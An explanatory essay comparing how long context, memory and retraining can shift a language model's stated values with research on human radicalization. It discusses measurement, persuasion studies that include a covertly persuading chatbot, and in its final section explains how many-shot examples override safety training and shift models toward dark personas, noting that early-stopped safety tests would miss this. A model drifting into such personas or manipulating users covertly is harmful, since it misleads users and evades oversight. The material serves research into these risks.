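# Can long exposure during use shift an AI model's values? The evidence compared with research on human radicalization

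## What can change in a model while it is being used

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same question differently at different points in a long session. Suppose a city official asks an assistant whether the city should let a group of street artists stage a loud performance in a public square. Two of the group's permits are stuck in a backlog, and neighbours have complained about noise before. The assistant says no, the city should enforce its permit rules. Over the next few hours, it reads council minutes and essays on free speech for the official, drafts letters and discusses their wording. Then the official asks the same question in the same words, and the assistant says yes.

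The dilemma comes from *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), in which Geng, Chen and colleagues questioned models before and after long discussion or reading and found that many answers changed. One explanation is that the exposure changed the models' values, and the natural comparison is with people who radicalize. Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to hold extremist views or to support or commit political violence. Belief and action are separate outcomes, since most people with extremist views never turn violent, and some who do have only a thin grasp of the ideology. Researchers have competing theories of how people radicalize, but the possible ways a language model could change are fewer and easier to describe.

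### Three routes: context, memory and retraining

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The context does change during use. It is all the text the model receives when it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far, documents, tool results and any notes. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, compares the context to a "working memory". Unlike a person's working memory, the context is stored outside the model. The model carries nothing over from one answer to the next except the text that the surrounding software supplies again.

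Examples or other text in the context can change a model's behaviour a great deal while its weights stay the same. This is called in-context learning. In the usual example, given in *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, and the model then translates a new word. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that, for a standard building block of these models, computing with the context is mathematically equivalent to computing without it on slightly different weights. Knowing that only the context changed is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. But the altered weights are not stored, and without the text the model computes with the original ones.

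The simplest way a model's behavior can change during use is through exposure within a single context. If an assistant reads essays in the morning, they are still in its context in the afternoon and can influence every later answer.

Memory carries exposure into later contexts. When a conversation grows too long, the software can apply compaction, which replaces the history with a summary written by the model so the conversation can continue, as Anthropic explains in its teaching material. Other systems keep notes between conversations. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude write files, and an automatic instruction makes it check them before starting any new task. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that builds a memory from a user's past chats without anyone asking it to.

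Stored text of this kind can affect a model's behavior on tasks to which it is irrelevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then set tasks to which those traits did not apply. The models chose worse settings for their tools in 38 to 83 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 12 percent with neutral memories. The team had refined its scenarios to provoke this error, so the figures do not measure how common it is in practice.

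Retraining is the only one of the three routes that alters the weights. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described in March 2026 how it turns users' interactions with its model into reward signals, uses them to adjust all the weights, and produces a new version about every five hours. Other providers tend to release new models only every few months, according to Cursor's account of its autocomplete model. Changes made by retraining reach every user and last beyond the end of a chat, but any one conversation has only a small, indirect influence on them.

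Accounts of the research do not always distinguish these routes. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng's summary for a wider audience, opens by describing the model Grok-4 as "being trained on" 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. In the experiment, the text was only in Grok-4's context, and the model's weights did not change.

### Measuring a shift

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question in the same context can get different answers. A shift is therefore a change in probabilities. In the definition of Geng and colleagues, it is the move from

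p(answer | question) to p(answer | question, context)

and, for actions, from

p(action | question) to p(action | question, context).

The starting point in each case is the clean baseline: the same model's response to the same question without the exposure.

Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Suppose the assistant answers yes about the street artists 30 percent of the time without any exposure. If the session changes nothing, an official who asks once in the morning and once in the afternoon will still get two different answers 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and half of those cases will be a no followed by a yes. If the session raises the chance of a yes to 50 percent by the afternoon, the two answers will differ 50 percent of the time, so a true shift of 20 points adds only 8 points to the rate of changed answers. Changed answers are much better evidence of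 a shift when the model gives nearly the same answer every time before exposure.

| Chance of "yes" before and after | True shift | Pairs of single answers that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | none | 42% |
| 30% and 50% | 20 points | 50% |
| 2% and 2% | none | 4% |
| 2% and 22% | 20 points | 23% |

Collecting more answers solves most of the problem. If the share of a given answer rises from 30 percent before the session to 50 percent after it, with 100 answers from each, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance error) is about 7 points, so the 20-point shift is unlikely to be chance. With ten answers from each, the standard error is about 21 points, and the same shift could easily be chance.

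Models' answers to real moral questions vary randomly by about this much. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked models ten times each about patients competing for scarce treatment. The most common answer made up a median of 63 to 84 percent of the trials, depending on the question. At those rates, two independent answers differ at least 27 to 47 percent of the time, although the difference may be a single step on a five-point scale. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports similar variation between whole test runs. In a simulated insider-trading scenario, the rate of violations varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between runs of 300 trials at identical settings. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, did not reduce this variation.

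Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends averaging over repeated answers and comparing results question by question. Wang estimates that on a coding test of 164 questions, a gap between two models has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant without these steps, but only 2 to 4 points with both. The same reasoning applies to comparing one model before and after exposure. Wang also points out that people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, so an experimenter can never ask a person the same question afresh. Researchers can easily do this with a model, which gives them an advantage over those who study radicalization in people.

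Geng and colleagues do not use the advantage fully. They report the share of answers that changed, but the protocol they describe has no control in which the model answers twice with nothing in between, so some of that change is probably noise. Their other measure, a rating of agreement from 0 to 100, counts any move away from the model's initial side as positive, which creates a bias if each rating rests on one answer. If a model is equally likely to answer 40 or 60, its second rating will average 50 whichever it gives first, and the measured shift will average 10 points without any exposure. In the study's favour, AIhub's summary reports that answers moved towards the politics of whatever the model had read, which random variation would not be expected to produce.

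Even the clean baseline, a question asked in an empty chat, is not fully neutral. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models choose between countries, or between outcomes such as saving a life and gaining money, either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one model, Llama-3.3-70B, the task significantly changed the choices between countries in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for rewording the prompt and 5 percent for changing the temperature. The bare question produced a distinctive pattern of answers and was often an outlier. A model's answers to moral questions in an empty chat may therefore not show how it would choose while doing a task.

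Irrelevant text can also change a model's answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of made-up words in front of exam questions. On one exam, GPT-5.5's average score rose by 0.3 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 10 points, after a correction for chance. The team estimated how much of the drop was due to chance by resampling answers the model had given without the filler, a method that studies of values could copy. These questions tested knowledge and reasoning, and moral answers may behave differently. But a fair test of the street-artist session needs to compare it with an equally long session about something else, as well as with the clean baseline.

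### What a changed answer may mean

A stated belief is the position a model gives when asked. Behaviour is what the model does, such as which tool it uses or which application it approves. The two can disagree even before any exposure. Hosseini and colleagues found that models rated patients as responsible for harmful habits almost exactly as much as people did (4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale). Most people then gave the scarce treatment to the less culpable patient, while the models overwhelmingly chose to decide at random. A shift in stated belief therefore does not guarantee a shift in behaviour. According to AIhub's summary, an agent can also deny any change of position and still act differently.

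Behaviour does not clearly show a model's values either. In one task from Geng and colleagues, a model acting as a border officer rejects a traveller whose documents are missing. A second model classifies the rejection as support for stricter immigration controls, but it could just as well be ordinary rule-following.

By a model's values, people usually mean its dispositions, which are tendencies to answer or act in a certain way across many situations. A single answer cannot establish a disposition. Trhlik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when writing a school essay, ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. With no task, it did so in none. Someone who saw only those two results might conclude that the model's values had changed, even though the only difference was the assignment.

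Even with chance ruled out, the assistant's yes to the street artists has several possible explanations. The assistant may have been responding to new information. If the council minutes showed that earlier performances had caused no trouble, changing the answer was good judgement. It may have been complying, because after hours of letters it could infer which answer the official wanted. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, a test of 16 models, found that the way a user phrases a belief affects whether a model goes along with it or keeps to what it learned in training. The assistant may also have been playing a role, answering in the voice of the civil libertarians whose essays it had just read, and researchers disagree about whether a role kept up for long enough counts as a change of values. Finally, the assistant's disposition may have changed.

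Experiments can partly separate these explanations. Giving the model the same facts in a short neutral note tests whether new information caused the change. If the answer reverts when a different user asks, the cause is more likely compliance. If it reverts when the user asks the model to drop the voice, the cause is more likely role-play. A changed disposition should persist through all of these tests and also appear in answers to questions the session never touched. Few studies test this thoroughly. Trhlik and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish a change in preferences from a change in the model's guess about what the user expects.

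### Four questions for every study

The evidence on models comes from very different experiments, and four questions make them comparable:

1. How large is the shift, compared with the clean baseline and with what repetition or neutral text would produce?
2. Does it grow gradually with more exposure, or does it jump early and then level off?
3. How far does it spread to matters unrelated to the exposure?
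4. Does it last?

A badly chosen test guarantees the answer to the last question. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of agents that rewrite their own instructions, points out that restoring the original prompt and clearing the memory gives the model exactly the same input as before. If the model's weights are also unchanged, its behavior will always return to what it was, apart from sampling noise.

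The informative tests remove only part of the exposure. In these tests, the model answers questions after a long stretch of unrelated work, after compaction has reduced the session to a summary, or in a new conversation where only its own notes remain. In a model with fixed weights, hysteresis, an effect that outlasts its cause, can occur only through text that has been kept. Geng and colleagues questioned the model immediately after the exposure and did not establish how long the shifts last.

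## How people radicalize, and how good the evidence is

Most theories of radicalization appeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when security officials wanted to recognise future terrorists before they acted. Many describe a gradual process, but psychologists disagree about whether it has a fixed order, what drives it, and how much exposure to extremist ideas contributes. These disagreements are a reason to be careful when applying the theories to a language model that shifts over a long session.

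*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) notes that researchers knew by 1981 that mental illness was no more common among terrorists than among other people of similar background. Poverty did not explain much either, since many terrorists of the 1970s came from middle-class and professional families. Newer theories therefore try to explain how fairly ordinary people come to support or commit violence.

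### Stages in a fixed order

In *The Staircase to Terrorism* (2005), the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam described radicalization as a climb through a six-floor building that narrows towards the top. On the ground floor are the many people who feel that their group gets less than it deserves. Some climb to the first floor to look for ways to improve their situation. Those who find none reach the second, where they grow angry at those they blame. On the third floor they adopt a morality that justifies terrorism, and on the fourth they join a terrorist group. On the fifth they learn to see enemy civilians as less than human, and therefore legitimate targets.

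In this theory, people must cross each floor to reach the next. Other stage theories from the same years make a similar assumption. In 2007, two New York Police Department analysts, Silber and Bhatt, studied eleven jihadist plots and described four stages: an ordinary life, a search for a new identity, indoctrination, and acceptance of a personal duty to fight. McCauley and Moskalenko object that Silber and Bhatt say little about the last step, from extreme opinion to violence, which matters most to the police.

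Moghaddam's claim that people move up the staircase in a fixed order can be tested, and it has found little support. Lygre, Eid and colleagues (2011), in *Terrorism as a process*, screened more than 2,500 publications on terrorism for evidence about the staircase and analysed 38 of them. They found support for most of the psychological processes that Moghaddam placed on the floors, such as feeling unfairly treated and dehumanizing enemies, but not for the claim that one leads to the next in the order he gave.

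Some cases contradict the order directly. Marc Sageman, who traced the family and friendship ties of 172 participants in anti-Western jihad, gives examples of people who joined a militant group through friends or relatives and took up its ideology only afterwards, reaching the fourth floor before the third. In *The Radicalization of Homegrown Jihadists*, King and Taylor (2011) compared five theories with the evidence and identified three contributing factors: a sense that one's group is worse off than it should be, identity conflicts, and personality.

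### Many mechanisms and no fixed order

McCauley and Moskalenko (2008), in *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization*, replace the idea of a single path to radicalization with twelve mechanisms, any of which can contribute. Four act on individuals: harm to oneself or one's family, anger over a political cause, gradual involvement in a radical group, and love for someone already in one. Five act on groups and three on whole populations.

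Personal and political grievances often mix. Andrei Zhelyabov, who helped plan the killing of Tsar Alexander II in 1881, had seen the police ignore a landowner's rape of his aunt. The university had expelled him over a minor protest, and he had spent four months in jail for a friendly note to a prisoner. Gradual involvement can feel undramatic to the person involved. An Italian militant denied ever deciding to become a terrorist and described "a step-by-step evolution" involving a friendship and work with comrades.

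The best-tested group mechanism is discussion among people who already agree. When experimenters bring together strangers who mostly lean one way on a political question, the group's average opinion becomes more extreme in that direction. The shift appears even in questionnaires that only the researcher sees, so participants are not just going along with the group. McCauley and Moskalenko think two explanations are needed. Members hear new arguments, most of which favour the side they already lean towards. They also admire the more extreme members and do not want to seem less committed than average. Experiments support both explanations, since opinions shift when people hear the arguments without knowing each other's positions, and also when they learn the positions without hearing the arguments.

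Isolation strengthens these effects, because members of an underground cell have no other group to check their moral judgements against. Repression can also make a movement more extreme by driving out its moderates. When police crack down on a protest, most participants give up and a few become more committed. The remaining group is more radical than the original, even though most individuals never moved towards violence.

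In ten of the twelve mechanisms, people identify with a group and react to a perceived threat to it. Reading extremist ideas features much less in the list than conflict, friendship and loss. But the website Radicalisation Research notes that no underlying theory explains why a person takes one pathway and not another. With twelve mechanisms, almost any life story will fit at least one after the fact. *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026) still presents a list, which now includes the loss of social ties that opens a person to new ideas and comrades.

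### Separating opinion from action

In 2008, McCauley and Moskalenko arranged people in one pyramid, with many sympathizers at the base and a few terrorists at the top. By 2017 they had replaced it with two pyramids, one for opinions and one for actions, because critics had shown that officials were treating radical opinions as an early form of violence.

| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
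|---|---|---|
| Top | Feel a personal duty to use violence | Terrorists: illegal action against civilians |
| Third | Justify violence for the cause | Radicals: illegal action |
| Second | Support the cause but not violence | Activists: legal action |
| Base | Do not care about the cause | Do nothing for it |

People can skip levels in either pyramid, moving up or down, and a high position in one does not imply a high position in the other. In polls, at least 5 percent of Muslims in the United States and Britain called suicide bombing in defence of Islam sometimes or often justified, which projects to about 50,000 adults in each country. Perhaps hundreds of people take part in jihadist violence. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. Some people act without holding radical ideas, for revenge, status or love, or to escape their problems.

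People who attack alone are harder to explain with McCauley and Moskalenko's theory, because no group draws them from opinion into action. Many of them have few social ties and a history of mental illness, and McCauley and Moskalenko argue that they resemble school shooters more than other terrorists. A few are socially well connected and seem to act out of sympathy for people they see as victims. Clayton Waagner, who shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, turned to action after holding his stillborn granddaughter. McCauley and Moskalenko accept that such cases challenge their theory, since a strong feeling appears to have turned an opinion directly into action.

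Language models show a similar gap between stated beliefs and behaviour, so studies of them also need to measure the two separately.

### Needs, narratives and networks

Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization* that terrorists' many motives, including revenge, honour and loyalty to a leader, are all forms of a single need to matter and be respected by others. Humiliation, failure, the threat of disgrace or a chance of glory can awaken this need. An ideology that justifies terrorism then offers a way to satisfy it. The ideology can be as simple as the belief that one's group has been wronged, that certain people are to blame, and that violence against them is both right and effective. A network of friends or relatives passes on the ideology and rewards those who live by it.

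In this account, radicalization is a change in the balance between goals. Most people want respect, but they also want to stay alive, look after their families and avoid killing anyone. As a person's commitment to the cause grows, these other goals matter less. A former member of the Tamil Tigers' suicide squad told the team that "family and relationships are forgotten in that place". A person can encounter the three ingredients in any order, so the theory is consistent with Sageman's cases of people who joined first and believed later.

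The experiments behind it each test only a small part of it. In one, students played a rigged video game after hearing that their score predicted their intelligence and success in life. Those who failed were more likely than those who succeeded to choose to do the next task in a group rather than alone. This fits the idea that failure makes people turn to groups, but the prize for the next task was a chocolate bar, and preferring teamwork is very different from supporting violence.

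For *Radicalization Leading to Violence* (2019), Bélanger, Moyano and colleagues asked 470 Canadians how detached they felt from Canadian society, whether they thought political violence was justified, and whether they would join a group "willing to use all means possible to defend its ideology". People who felt more detached tended to support violence more, and those who supported it more tended to be more interested in joining. Surveys in Pakistan and Spain found the same pattern. A one-time survey cannot show which came first, so the team also ran an experiment that made American participants feel alienated. Their results suggest that alienation raises support for violence partly by making violence seem morally justified. All four studies measured attitudes, and none observed anyone joining a group or committing violence.

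McCauley and Moskalenko object that a need this general is hard to tell apart from older ideas about people who feel they have less status than they deserve. It is also hard to observe from outside. Still, reading has a definite role in the theory. Kruglanski and colleagues describe work by Rothschild, Abdollahi and Pyszczynski, in which reminders of death made Shiite Muslims in Iran more hostile to the West. When participants also read verses from the Koran about compassion, the same reminders made them less hostile to the United States. The verses changed how participants responded to a concern that the experimenters had already raised.

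### How a small step leads to a larger one

Most of these theories assume that people become involved gradually. The classic evidence comes from Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser's *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In the first experiment, a caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about the soap they used at home. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of those who had received no earlier call. In a third group, women agreed to answer the questions but the caller never asked them, and 33 percent later agreed to the visit. Carrying out the small request therefore seems to have mattered more than agreeing to it.

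The second experiment tested whether the effect is limited to one issue. The large request was to put a big, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" in the front yard. When this was the first request, 17 percent of people agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had accepted a small sign about safe driving two weeks earlier. The experimenters had first asked another group to sign a petition for keeping California beautiful, which differed from the large request in both topic and task. In this group, 47 percent agreed to the big sign, even though a different person made the second request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

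Later results were weaker than the jump from 17 to 76 percent, which is not typical. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled fifteen years of these experiments and found a small average effect. In nearly half the studies, the first request made no difference or made people less likely to agree to the second.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s used much smaller steps and much higher stakes. A volunteer in the role of teacher gave what seemed to be electric shocks to a learner, actually an actor, for every wrong answer. The shocks rose from 15 to 450 volts in 30 steps of 15. McCauley and Moskalenko report that about 60 percent of volunteers reached 450 volts in the basic version. In a less famous version, the experimenter left the room and a second "teacher", also an actor, proposed raising the voltage after each mistake. Without the experimenter's authority,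 20 percent still reached 450 volts.

McCauley and Moskalenko attribute these 20 percent to self-justification. If 300 volts was acceptable, it is hard to say why 315 is not, and refusing means admitting that the last shock was wrong too. They link this to research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's view of oneself. In dissonance experiments, people who had told someone that a dull task was fun, or written an essay for a cause they opposed, tended to find reasons why they had been right.

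The steps alone cannot account for Milgram's results, because volunteers also needed someone to keep pushing them to go higher. In a version where they chose the voltage themselves on the same finely graded panel, 38 of the 40 stopped by 150 volts. Milgram measured only behaviour, so nobody knows whether the volunteers' attitudes to the learner changed as the voltage rose.

The Stanford prison experiment, in which student "guards" became crueller to student "prisoners" over several days, is even weaker evidence. Thibault Le Texier's 2019 study of the archives showed that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners, although McCauley and Moskalenko describe the guards as acting on their own.

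### What studies of known terrorists can establish

Much of the evidence for the theories comes from researchers collecting the histories of known terrorists and looking for what they share. Gartenstein-Ross and Grossman did this in 2009 with 117 jihadists from the United States and Britain and found that political grievance was the strongest common element. As they recognised, many peaceful Muslims may feel the same grievances. Without a comparison group, the finding cannot show that grievance raises anyone's chance of becoming a terrorist.

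In a rare study with a comparison group, Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists with 28 nonviolent radicals who held views such as support for a caliphate. Distrust of government, hatred of Western foreign policy and some sense of exclusion were common in both groups, and many people in both had gone through an identity crisis. A study of the terrorists alone could have mistaken any of these for a cause of violence. The radicals were more likely to have studied at university, held jobs and joined political protests, while the terrorists had a shallower understanding of Islam and, in many cases, friends among whom violence brought status.

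Even this comparison is uneven, because the researchers reconstructed the terrorists' lives from court records and news reports but interviewed 20 of the 28 radicals at length. People usually sound more thoughtful about religion in a long interview than in a court file.

Systematic reviews combine many studies that include people who never radicalized. *Cognitive and Behavioral Radicalization* (Wolfowicz and colleagues, 2021) pooled results on more than 100 possible risk and protective factors. Age, income and other demographic traits had the weakest links with radicalization. Experiences and attitudes had stronger links, and the strongest tended to be with psychological traits and factors that also predict ordinary crime, such as low self-control. No single trait comes close to identifying who will become violent. Most of the data come from surveys taken at one time, which can't show whether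 a factor causes radicalization or results from it.

### Whether exposure alone is enough

A second review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, published in 2022, dealt with media. Coming across radical content online had a correlation of 0.24 with radical attitudes and 0.23 with radical behaviour. For actively looking for such content, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.28. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.24, exposure accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in attitudes.) In the few experiments that randomly assigned people to see such material, the average effect was only 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval that included zero. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. A likely reason for the gap between the correlations and the experimental results is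 that people who already lean towards extremism find more extremist material.

Recommendation systems raise the same problem, since they respond to what people choose to watch. Audits of YouTube have produced conflicting results about where its recommendations lead. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one audit that found a filter bubble, strongest for right-leaning users. Another audit it describes, covering 800 political channels, found that the algorithm favoured mainstream and neutral content. Neither result shows how the videos affect viewers' opinions.

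Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that looked like YouTube, using real YouTube videos, and recommended a balanced mix to some participants and increasingly one-sided videos to others. The one-sided recommendations had little effect on opinions about policy. The exposure was short and concerned ordinary political issues, so the result does not rule out slower effects or effects on a few vulnerable people. But it is evidence against the idea that a run of one-sided videos is enough to radicalize a typical viewer.

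*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a longer experiment, which recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot assistant the team had built. After four weeks of normal use, the assistant began to argue covertly against some participants' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified assistant for the same eight weeks, and some then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Earlier in the project, the team had also paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some a slanted account of the subject and others a balanced one.

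| Exposure | Shift towards the side argued (standard deviations) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Covert argument over eight weeks | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 0.027 |
| Discussion of social media with a slanted assistant | 0.168 | 0.037 |
| The same, three weeks later | 0.101 | 0.040 |

In a ballot on the $1,500 monthly payment, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert campaign's effect could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

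The covert campaign failed largely because participants saw so little of it. Those whose assistant favoured basic income averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it in eight weeks, and those whose assistant opposed it averaged 1.8. Forty percent of participants never encountered the argument. If the campaign had no effect on them, its average effect on the others was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6), still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is to slip a topic into ordinary chatbot use. It is much weaker evidence of what weeks of concentrated argument would do, which is closer to the situation of a language model with a long document in its context.

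When people do engage with an argument, chatbots can be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots beat even champion debaters, apparently because they supply more information faster. The information does not have to be true to persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, and belief moved substantially in both directions. These are changes of opinion on one question, and they do not suggest that any participant moved closer to violence.

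In *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (2026), Jonas Kunst, Milan Obaidi and colleagues review research on how AI could contribute to radicalization and propose four stages. Recommendation systems first expose people to extreme content. Personalized feeds and automated accounts then reinforce it and make extreme views seem common. Extremist groups absorb the person, with AI companions and bots expressing approval alongside human members, and this can lead to violence. Obaidi stresses in a University of Copenhagen press release (2026) that "AI does not create radicalisation out of the blue" but amplifies known mechanisms in people who are already isolated, insecure or aggrieved.

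That conclusion fits the experiments on exposure well. The four stages are less well supported. Like Moghaddam's staircase, they arrange plausible mechanisms in a sequence, so they need to pass the kind of test the staircase failed, which is whether people who go through one stage become more likely to enter the next.

### Five features to look for in models

The research on people suggests five features that would make a shift in a language model resemble radicalization. Each needs its own comparison.

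One idea is that small steps make the next step easier. Researchers can test this in AI models by using Freedman and Fraser's design directly, giving some models a small request before a large one and others only the large one. A steady rise in extreme answers as the context grows is not enough to show this effect, since the amount of text alone could cause it.

Being bound by one's own earlier acts is a narrower effect. Milgram's volunteers, for example, had given the earlier shocks themselves. A test for this effect in a model would keep the text in the context the same and change only whether the model or someone else wrote it. If the model's own words influence it no more than someone else's, self-justification is a poor explanation for any shift in its values.

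Almost every theory of radicalization includes grievance. Moghaddam's staircase model starts with it, and Kruglanski's account includes an ideology about wrongs and who is to blame for them. Researchers can test for a similar effect in an AI model without settling whether the model feels anything. They can compare unfair treatment with equally hard or tedious work under fair conditions and see whether the model's answers or actions differ.

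Radicalization differs from ordinary persuasion in that it spreads from one issue to a person's whole outlook. The Californians who signed a petition about the beauty of their state became more willing to promote safe driving, but radicals change much more than that. In the Weather Underground, an American anti-war group that turned to terrorism in the 1970s, members came to judge every act by political standards, including who slept with whom. If a model changes its answer about street artists after reading about them, that is not evidence of this kind of spread.

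The last feature is persistence after the exposure ends. In people, the effects of persuasion can outlast the conversation. About 60 percent of the effect of the slanted discussion of social media remained after three weeks. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days. Lasting effects can still be reversible. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections undid the beliefs their chatbots had promoted. Extremism can last for years, but the exposure rarely stops during that time. In *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession*, Kruglanski attributes its long duration in humans to a compelling narrative and to trusted friends and relatives who keep confirming it. A model's saved notes could reinforce a narrative in the same way.

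## Repeated examples in the prompt: a formula and its tests

Many-shot prompting means placing dozens or hundreds of worked examples in a model's context before asking it a new question. Few people use an assistant this way, but the method is useful for research because experimenters can measure exposure by counting the examples. A life story or a long conversation has no equivalent unit. Researchers can then plot the model's behaviour against the number of examples and see whether it changes gradually or suddenly.

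In 2024, researchers found that a prompt with many examples can weaken a model's safety training. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) offered a general explanation of why more examples have more effect. A model learning from its context behaves roughly like someone using Bayes's rule to revise a probability when new evidence comes in.

### Each example as evidence about a persona

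In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to personas. A model trained on text by many kinds of people can write like them, and further training makes the helpful assistant its default persona. The researchers treat each example in the prompt as evidence about which persona the model should express. Suppose one example is a question about whether the model would say that it does whatever it takes to get what it wants, followed by the answer "yes". A ruthless person would give that answer much more often than a helpful assistant would, so the example favours a ruthless persona.

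The account compares the new persona with everything else. The odds of the new persona are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, so odds of 1 mean 50 percent. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds before the examples by a second ratio, which is how likely the examples are under the new persona compared with how likely they are otherwise. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

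log odds after = log odds before + log [p(examples | new persona) / p(examples | anything else)]

The first term on the right, b, is the model's starting position. It is well below zero for a persona that safety training has suppressed.

To work out the second term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that a persona pays a fixed penalty for every example that contradicts it. If all N examples fit the new persona, it pays nothing and the alternative pays N penalties, so the evidence grows in proportion to N. In practice, models respond less and less to each further example. The nth example therefore contributes only A·n^(−α), where A is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. If α were 0, every example would count equally, and the higher it is, the less the later examples count. Adding up the contributions of all N examples gives approximately

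[A / (1 − α)] · N^(1−α)

and writing γ for A / (1 − α) produces the formula:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

The probability of the new persona is then 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). It passes 50 percent when the log odds reach zero, which happens when γN^(1−α) equals −b. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The "belief" in the paper's title refers to this probability. The formula describes how the model behaves, whether or not the model has beliefs in any richer sense.

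### Steady evidence and uneven behaviour

The formula implies that two models can have the same crossover point even if one starts out more opposed to the persona. In an invented case, Model A has b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, so its crossover point is (4/0.5)² = 64 examples. Model B has the same α and starts out more opposed, with b = −8, but each example moves it twice as far, with γ = 1, so its crossover point is also 64.

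| Examples | Model A: log odds | Model A: chance of new persona | Model B: log odds | Model B: chance of new persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −8 | under 0.1% |
| 4 | −3 | 5% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | −4 | 2% |
| 36 | −1 | 27% | −2 | 12% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% |
| 144 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

The evidence grows by the same amount from each row to the next, but the behaviour changes unevenly. Model A's chance of expressing the persona rises by 3 points in the first step and by 23 points in the fourth. Model B's rises from 12 to 88 percent between 36 and 100 examples, a range that accounts for only a third of the evidence in the table. After 16 examples, Model B has half the evidence it needs to cross over but still shows the persona only 2 percent of the time, so a safety test that stopped there would probably detect nothing wrong.

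Whether the change counts as gradual depends on the model and on the scale of the chart. Bigelow and colleagues plot behaviour against N^(1−α), which produces an S-shaped curve. Measured against the number of examples itself, Model A's shift is fairly even, at about 0.6 points per example up to 16 examples, 0.8 from 16 to 64, and 0.5 from 64 to 144. Model B's shift looks much more abrupt. The same process can therefore produce gradual or sudden change, and a sudden change in behaviour does not show that the evidence behind it changed suddenly.

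### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with five questionnaires of 1,000 yes-or-no questions each. The questionnaires cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For half the questions, the answer that fits the persona is no, so a model cannot match the persona by always agreeing. Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 answered questions, laid out as earlier turns of a chat, followed by a new question from the same questionnaire. The team drew 100 random sets of examples for each length. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model instead of collecting single answers, which avoids most of the random variation that affects other studies of changed answers.

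The main tests used three small open models. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For the crossover points, it was 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97, in the same order. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B followed the same kind of curve but began to match the personas after only a few examples. The formula also worked in a task that didn't involve personality, where the examples swapped the labels for good and bad financial news, although the model needed many more examples to learn the swap.

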